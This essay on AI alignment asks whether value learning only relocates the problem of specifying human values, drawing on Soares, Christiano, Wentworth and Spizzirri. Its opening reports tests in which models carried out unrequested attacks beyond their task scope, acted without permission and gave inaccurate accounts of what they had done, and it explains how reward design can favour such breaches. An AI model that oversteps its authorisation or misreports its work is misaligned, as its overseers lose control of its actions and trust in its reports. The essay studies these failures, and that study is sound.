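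The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour when it tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to The Next Web's September 2026 report on the tests, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were simulated and ran without the usual filters, so the percentages do not show how often the public version would do this.

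OpenAI found related problems in a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved the release it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Digital Trends, it could continue a task without asking for permission and use outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI did not say publicly how often the model behaved in these ways, so nobody outside the company can compare it with the one the Institute tested.

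These cases resemble the broom in that the systems went to extreme lengths to finish a limited task. Barnett could fairly answer that language models still do what people mean in most everyday requests, and that none of these systems took an English sentence absurdly literally. But the cases weaken his broader prediction and support Yudkowsky's distinction between what a system can predict and what it does. The reports do not mention whether testers asked the models to state their limits, but a model that can plan an attack on a computer network can almost certainly repeat a list of permitted targets.

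The specification may still have been at fault, and not only the models' motives. Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 Astra got better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but worse at respecting limits. Jain said the balance between the two is hard to find. A reward function could produce this pattern. Suppose training gives a model 1 point for finishing a task and takes away 2 for a breach of its authority, but graders notice only one breach in ten. A breach then loses the model 0.2 points on average. If the breach raises the chance of finishing from 50 to 80 per cent, it also gains the model 0.3 points on average, so training will favour it even in a model that has fully learned the rule. A larger penalty would deter the breach, but if graders sometimes mistook permitted steps for breaches, it would also teach the model to give up on work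 it was allowed to finish.

OpenAI has not said that this is what happened, and it plans to investigate the cause. If something like this did happen, the fault lay in what the designers rewarded, as with CoastRunners. The designers could have a language model with good moral judgement do the grading, much as Barnett suggests. But that grader would still have to know what the agent had done, and OpenAI found that it could not rely on GPT-6.1 Astra's own account of its work.

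## Whether the charge proves too much

A language model that grades an agent's work needs an accurate account of what the agent did, which designers must find a way to supply. Critics can find a similar requirement in every form of value learning. Defenders reply that every other alignment proposal has one too, so the charge proves too much. Writing the charge out as an argument makes this reply easier to judge.

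1. Value learning works only if people supply an input that settles what people value, such as an error model, a set of judgements or a written text.
2. Any proposal that needs such an input only relocates the value specification problem.
3. Relocating a problem is not progress on it.
4. Therefore, value learning is not progress on the value specification problem.

Premise 1 has good support. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem establishes it for methods that learn from behaviour alone, and the other methods need raters, texts or models of people for the same purpose. Premises 2 and 3 don't mention value learning, so anyone who accepts them must apply them to every proposal that needs an input of this kind. The defenders' reply relies on this consequence.

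### The form of the reply

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. In the eleventh century, Anselm argued that God must exist, because God is by definition the greatest conceivable being and it is greater to exist than not to. The monk Gaunilo answered that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. He could show that Anselm's argument contained a faulty step without finding it. The name can be confusing, as Alexander admitted under his essay *Proving Too Much* (2013), because people use it for both the fault and the technique of pointing it out.

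In *On Proving Too Much*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi distinguishes three things people can mean by this reply. They may accept the form of the argument and infer that a premise is false. They may accept the premises and infer that the conclusion doesn't follow. Or they may claim only that the argument is inconclusive. He urges anyone who uses the reply to decide which they mean.

Which premise of the relocation charge is open to question depends on what "relocate" means. If a proposal relocates a problem whenever it leaves people with some component to get right, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 3 is false. Encryption relocates the problem of secrecy from the messages to the key, and almost everyone counts that as progress. If a proposal relocates a problem only when the remaining component is as hard to get right as the original, premise 3 is true, but premise 2 needs evidence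 about each proposal, because the input a proposal needs can be much easier to find than a full account of human values.

A critic can make both premises true by using the broad meaning in premise 2 and the narrow one in premise 3, but then the conclusion does not follow. So the argument fails however she reads it. The charge may still give people a reason to be suspicious of value learning, but on Mizrahi's weakest reading it does no more than that.

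### Nine proposals and what people must get right

Defenders usually illustrate this reply with other alignment proposals instead of encryption. One is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system satisfies a precise statement about its behaviour. Another comes from Spizzirri (2025), who proposes in *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment* that AI agents should develop values through long interaction with people and each other, so that nobody has to encode them. He plans to test this in Minecraft, with "infant" agents that can be hungry, hurt, curious or lonely and that learn from teacher agents that can speak. He had no results when he wrote the essay.

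| Proposal | What people still have to get right | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rewards | The whole reward function | It leaves out something important, such as finishing the race |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The error model | It treats something a person wants as a mistake |
| Assistance games | The set of possible goals and the model of how people pursue them | The person's real goal is not in the set |
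| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | The raters, their instructions and the way of combining their answers | Raters prefer answers that flatter them |
| Written principles | The text and the model that applies it | The model reads a broad principle narrowly |
| Debate | A judge who can settle the last small claim | The last claim is about values, and she gets it wrong |
| Corrigibility (staying open to correction) | What counts as a legitimate correction, and people who notice when to make one | The system manipulates people into approving of what it does |
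| Formal verification | The formal statement and the model of the world behind the proof | The system satisfies the statement and does harm that the statement does not cover |
| Values that develop through interaction | The training environment and the tests of the resulting values | Agents learn to predict people in order to manipulate them |

Formal verification is a useful case because its proofs can be flawless. Suppose engineers prove that a lift will never open its doors between floors. A lift that never opened its doors at all would also satisfy that statement, while trapping its passengers. The engineers could also require the doors to open at the floor a passenger chose, but they would then have to decide what the lift should do in a fire. As with the Kepler conjecture, people still have to judge whether the formal statement is the right one.

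Hand-written rewards, unlike the other proposals, don't move the problem anywhere. People have to supply the reward function itself, so this row shows the difficulty that the other proposals are meant to reduce. The other eight do leave people with something to get right, as defenders claim. But the table doesn't show how hard each of these things is to get right, and it doesn't count against a critic who thinks all nine proposals fail.

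### Perhaps every proposal fails

An objection that applies to every proposal may still be correct. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, and that doesn't mean the principle proves too much. A critic of value learning can likewise accept that no alignment proposal so far has made progress on specifying values.

*One Man's Modus Ponens* describes how, when a valid argument leads to a surprising conclusion, one person accepts the conclusion and another rejects a premise. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that relocation is never progress and 95 per cent sure that at least one alignment proposal has made progress. If every proposal relocates the problem, these two claims can't both be true, so her probabilities for them should add up to at most 100 per cent. She has to lower at least one, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

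Gaunilo had an easier task because nobody believes in the perfect island, whereas some people who study alignment believe something close to the conclusion that defenders call absurd. Spizzirri cites a 2025 paper in which J. Yao argues that alignment rests on a "fundamental logical contradiction". A commenter on a survey of alignment plans guessed that the field had made very little progress in recent years, despite the talent and money going into it. Defenders therefore cannot refute the charge just by listing other proposals that it would also count against.

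The encryption example does not have this weakness. A critic who keeps premise 3 in its general form has to deny that encryption made secrets easier to keep. She could restrict the premise to human values, but she would then need a reason to treat values differently from secrets. The natural reason is that the relocated part always contains all of human values in another form. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not show this, because it does not establish how large the necessary assumption must be.

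Yao's results do not show it either. As Spizzirri reports them, one is that safe policies have measure zero among all policies, so a policy chosen at random would have no chance of being safe. But designers do not choose at random. The number ½ also has measure zero among the numbers between 0 and 1, and anyone can write it down. Another result is that checking whether a policy is safe belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. Particular cases may still be easy, and designers can choose systems that are easier to check.

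### Soares's survey of alignment plans

A critic can also deny that her objection applies equally to every proposal. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares argues that most of the plans he discusses assume the hard part away, but he makes exceptions. He judges each plan by whether it addresses what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which he expects an AI's abilities to start working in many new situations while its good behaviour does not carry over to them. He wrote much of the survey as conversations with imaginary versions of other researchers, and warned that he might be misrepresenting them.

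One of the plans is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares agrees that truthfulness would be valuable, but sees no reason to expect it to survive the turn better than any other goal. To define it, designers have to decide what a system may leave out and which ways of explaining an alien idea amount to manipulation. He therefore thinks truthfulness is an even harder target than the one it replaces. In the comments, one of the people behind the proposal agreed that truthfulness and alignment are hard to achieve for similar reasons, and said they had not offered truthfulness as a way around those difficulties.

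He makes a similar objection to eliciting latent knowledge, the plan to train a reporter that answers questions about what an AI knows. After the turn, the AI might think in concepts that the reporter cannot interpret. If the reporter's abilities grew fast enough to keep up, designers would have to keep the reporter honest through the same change. The plan would then fail the termination test, because its last step would require solving the original problem.

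Soares is kinder to Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Wentworth suspects that useful concepts share a common format, which depends more on the structure of the world than on the mind using them. If so, researchers might find the concepts inside an AI and select the ones they want it to pursue. Soares doubts that Wentworth's idea is true in the way the plan requires, and does not expect the work to succeed. He praises it anyway, because success would solve a large part of the problem as he sees it. He also supports work on interpreting the insides of AI systems, though he expects it mainly to help other plans. He wrote that he was "slightly pleasantly surprised" by how many research directions had something to do with the hard part.

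So someone can accuse some plans of dodging the hard part without condemning them all. But the hard part Soares has in mind, as in his dispute with Barnett, is getting an AI to pursue a chosen goal rather than specifying values. His example is a machine meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Chemists can specify diamond exactly, as carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, yet Soares thinks people have basically no idea how to build a machine that would keep pursuing that goal after the turn. Another of his imaginary opponents suggests training an AI on the one true objective function until it is both capable and good. Soares rejects this plan too, because he expects many of the AI's abilities to come from outside the training.

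His remarks on corrigibility show that a plan can help with one of the two problems without solving the other. He thinks a corrigible AI is plausibly much easier to achieve than one that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes, partly because corrigibility is simpler to conceptualise. If he is right, choosing it as the target reduces the specification problem. But he adds that designers would still need to work out how to aim an AI at this simpler target, and how to tell what the AI is pursuing after the turn.

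People can disagree about which part of a problem is the hard part. Shah replied that the plans he favoured did little about a sharp left turn because he thought one unlikely. A critic of value learning has less to prove on this point, since defenders already agree that specifying human values is hard.

### Christiano and Wentworth on where the difficulty went

The survey also led to an argument about how to tell whether a plan has only moved the difficulty elsewhere. Christiano complained that Soares's objection to eliciting latent knowledge was too vague to use. He wanted an example of how an AI might think that would cause the reporter to fail. His own group tries to write down such examples by imagining an AI that extends its abilities by building a causal model of the world, following long chains of deduction, or learning from trial and error after its release. They then check whether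 a proposed alignment method would keep working in each case and add any gaps to a list of problems to solve.

Wentworth objected that this approach assumes someone can already state the hard part concretely. If the hard part is finding the right statement, researchers who work only on clearly stated problems will miss it. He said people often notice the same kind of obstacle in one plan after another before they can define it, and that they should then try to define it while dismissing most plans that ignore it. He compared waiting for a precise statement to insisting that nobody has any idea whether an updated COVID vaccine works until a large trial is complete.

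Christiano answered that a concrete problem need not be formal. It is enough to describe how a particular plan would fail, and to be willing to change one's mind if the failure turns out to be somewhere else. He imagined a cryptographer working on man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an attacker poses as each of two people to the other, gives them both the attacker's key, and reads everything they send. Better ways of distributing keys can prevent this. In his example, a sceptic tells the cryptographer that he is wasting his time, because the real difficulty is that security is hard. Christiano granted that distributing keys properly does not solve security as a whole. But he thought people make progress by working on attacks they can describe, and that anyone who sees a deeper pattern should be able to show it in a particular case.

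The history of cryptography gives him some support, because it shows that people can make progress on part of a problem before anyone has stated the whole of it exactly. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a rigorous definition of secure public-key encryption only in 1982. But cryptographers could recognise a failure before then, since an attacker who can read a message has clearly broken the system. A failed alignment plan might look like a success, just as a stolen diamond can appear safe when the thief controls the camera, so Wentworth's worry is more serious for alignment than for encryption.

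Christiano expected critics to say he was precise about the parts that don't matter and vague about the parts where he had put all the difficulty. This is the relocation charge, and his standard gives a fair way to test it. A critic who thinks a plan has moved the difficulty should be able to say where it went and describe a case in which the plan fails there. The charge against inverse reinforcement learning meets this standard, because critics locate the difficulty in the error model and can use the smoker as their case.

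### "Everyone does it" is no excuse

Some defenders might also argue from the table that if every proposal leaves people with something to get right, nobody is entitled to complain about what value learning leaves. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky describes someone who reasons this way about science. This person says that because science also depends on assumptions nobody can prove, nobody should criticise him for his own beliefs, however silly.

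Yudkowsky accepts that everyone has to assume something. Suppose a person draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white, and wants to know how likely the next one is to be red. If she assumes that every fixed proportion of red was equally likely at the start, the answer is 4/11. If she assumes that the urn began with ten balls of each colour, seven of the eleven remaining balls are red, so the answer is 7/11. She cannot get an answer from the draws alone. But this does not make all assumptions equally good. The second one implies that the urn will be empty after 20 draws, so she can find out whether it is wrong.

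He concludes that people should keep all their assumptions open to examination, even though they have to rely on some of them to do it. A defender of value learning may therefore point out that her rivals need assumptions too, but she still has to show that her error model is a good one. Likewise, if nobody can avoid making assumptions, a critic can't treat making one as a special fault of value learning.

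The comparison with science makes the assumptions in value learning look easier to test than they are. People can test an assumption about an urn by drawing more balls, but they cannot learn from more of the smoker's behaviour whether her discounting is an error or part of what she wants. They can still examine an assumption about her discounting by asking what it implies in other cases and whether they could accept the results. If a machine that treated her discounting as a want would help her smoke tonight's cigarettes while hiding tomorrow's, most people would take that as a reason to reject the assumption. This check is weaker than an experiment, because people may disagree about which results are acceptable.

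### Asking for less

Some designers avoid much of the problem by building machines that do less. The designers of a translation program need a standard for good translations, but they do not need to decide whether liberty matters more than equality. Premise 1 would be false of such a program, because people can supply everything it needs without settling what they value in general. If so, the charge does not apply to every proposal, and the reply that it does is wrong.

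A small task can still involve a lot of judgement. Soares mentions an AI that has to put two identical strawberries on a plate and do nothing else. He considers this harder than filling the universe with diamond, partly because "nothing else" requires restraint. A very capable machine might build a laboratory to copy the strawberry, or stop people from interrupting it, and its designers would have to specify which of these side effects they minded. This difficulty hardly arises for a translation program with no power to act in the world. Limiting what the machine can do therefore makes specification easier, as does choosing a modest goal.

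In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that limited systems would not make the world as a whole safe, because he sees no way to get everyone to limit themselves to safe, weak problems. A company that builds only translation programs does not stop another from building something dangerous. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed dividing AI into separate services, each handling part of a larger job without broad goals of its own. Soares expects that the services will either be too weak to matter or include one powerful enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, limited systems reduce the specification problem for the people who build them without making the most dangerous systems any safer.

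Designers can also limit a value learner to a narrow task, such as driving. So to find out whether learning values is easier than writing them down, we have to compare the two methods on the same task. If we compare a hand-written score for translations with a value learner meant to run a city, most of the difference we find will be because running a city is harder than translating.

### How Spizzirri narrowed the specification trap

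In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri criticises the four main methods of value learning, but his own proposal also relocates the problem. He argues that facts about what people do cannot establish what ought to happen, that some values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common scale, and that any fixed account of values will stop fitting the world as AI changes it. In an early version of the paper, he concluded that together these difficulties prevent any method that represents human values as a formal object from producing robust alignment, meaning alignment that lasts as systems become more capable, more independent and more exposed to new conditions.

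He proposed letting values develop through interaction instead. But he acknowledged that designers would still have to specify the architecture, the training environment, the objectives and the criteria for success, and he described this as relocating the hard choices. He defended the move by arguing that researchers can observe how a system develops, run experiments and correct what goes wrong, whereas the failures of specified values are built into the method.

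This is a reasonable defence, but defenders of value learning use the same one when they say that errors in the relocated part are easier to detect. If relocation counts against their methods, it also counts against his, and both sides can answer that the relocated choices are more manageable. His case for that answer is not obviously better than theirs, since he wrote in the same version that checking whether developed values are genuine is at least as hard as checking specified ones. The early argument therefore proves too much as an objection to all specification.

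A later version, from 2026, objects only to closed specification. Spizzirri calls a system closed if its objective and the concepts it uses to interpret values stay fixed while it operates. Suppose a machine may act on people only with their consent, and treats any uncoerced "yes" as consent. If it becomes so persuasive that almost everyone agrees to whatever it suggests, it can follow its rule perfectly while people lose control of their decisions. Retraining it every hour would not make it open in his sense, because it would still pursue a fixed target between updates. An open system would revise its concept of consent as it learned how its persuasion affected people.

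The narrower version is an improvement. Spizzirri's objection no longer applies to his own proposal just because it specifies something. He accepts that closed specifications can be adequate for tools under human supervision. He also says that a closed system that stays aligned as it becomes more capable and independent would prove him wrong.

But the change still relocates the problem, because an open system needs a way to distinguish moral learning from manipulation. Suppose it talks to the smoker, her doctor and a tobacco company, and comes to think that her craving deserves more respect than it had believed. It may have learned something about her freedom, or the company may have misled it. If designers fix the standard for telling these apart, part of the system is closed again. If the system can revise the standard, it needs a way to tell good revisions from bad ones, and the termination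 test applies to that too.

Spizzirri compares the process to the moral development of children. Psychologists can observe that development and try to correct it when it goes wrong, because they already have a rough idea of what a decent adult is like. To supervise an open system in the same way, people would need a similar idea of what good values look like in a machine that may be nothing like a child. He admits that monitoring could become a closed specification, and that critics may call "open specification" a placeholder for a solution. The narrowing answers the complaint that he condemns his own method, but he still has to show that rules for revising values are easier to get right than the values themselves.

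### A strong charge and a weak one

Critics can mean two things by the relocation charge. The strong charge is that relocating a problem is never progress, which encryption refutes. The weak charge is that anyone who proposes to relocate the value specification problem must show what became smaller, easier to check, more widely agreed or more tolerant of mistakes. The weak charge applies to every proposal in the table except hand-written rewards, which do not relocate anything, but it does not prove too much, because a proposal can meet the demand. Regulators likewise require evidence that a new medicine works, and applying that rule to every new medicine does not make it a bad rule.

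Researchers have sometimes met, on a small scale, the demand to show what moving the problem makes easier. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person choose the better of two short clips about 900 times, which took her less than an hour. A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less graceful flip. The person's judgement still had to be right, but she could recognise a good backflip without being able to define one. The researchers did not show that people could judge a plan for running a city as reliably, so a defender who wants to use the same method there would need separate evidence.

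The weak charge also leaves open the possibility that the proposer has shrunk the problem without showing it. A critic who wants to claim that an error model is as hard to specify as human values would have to compare how hard the two are to specify.
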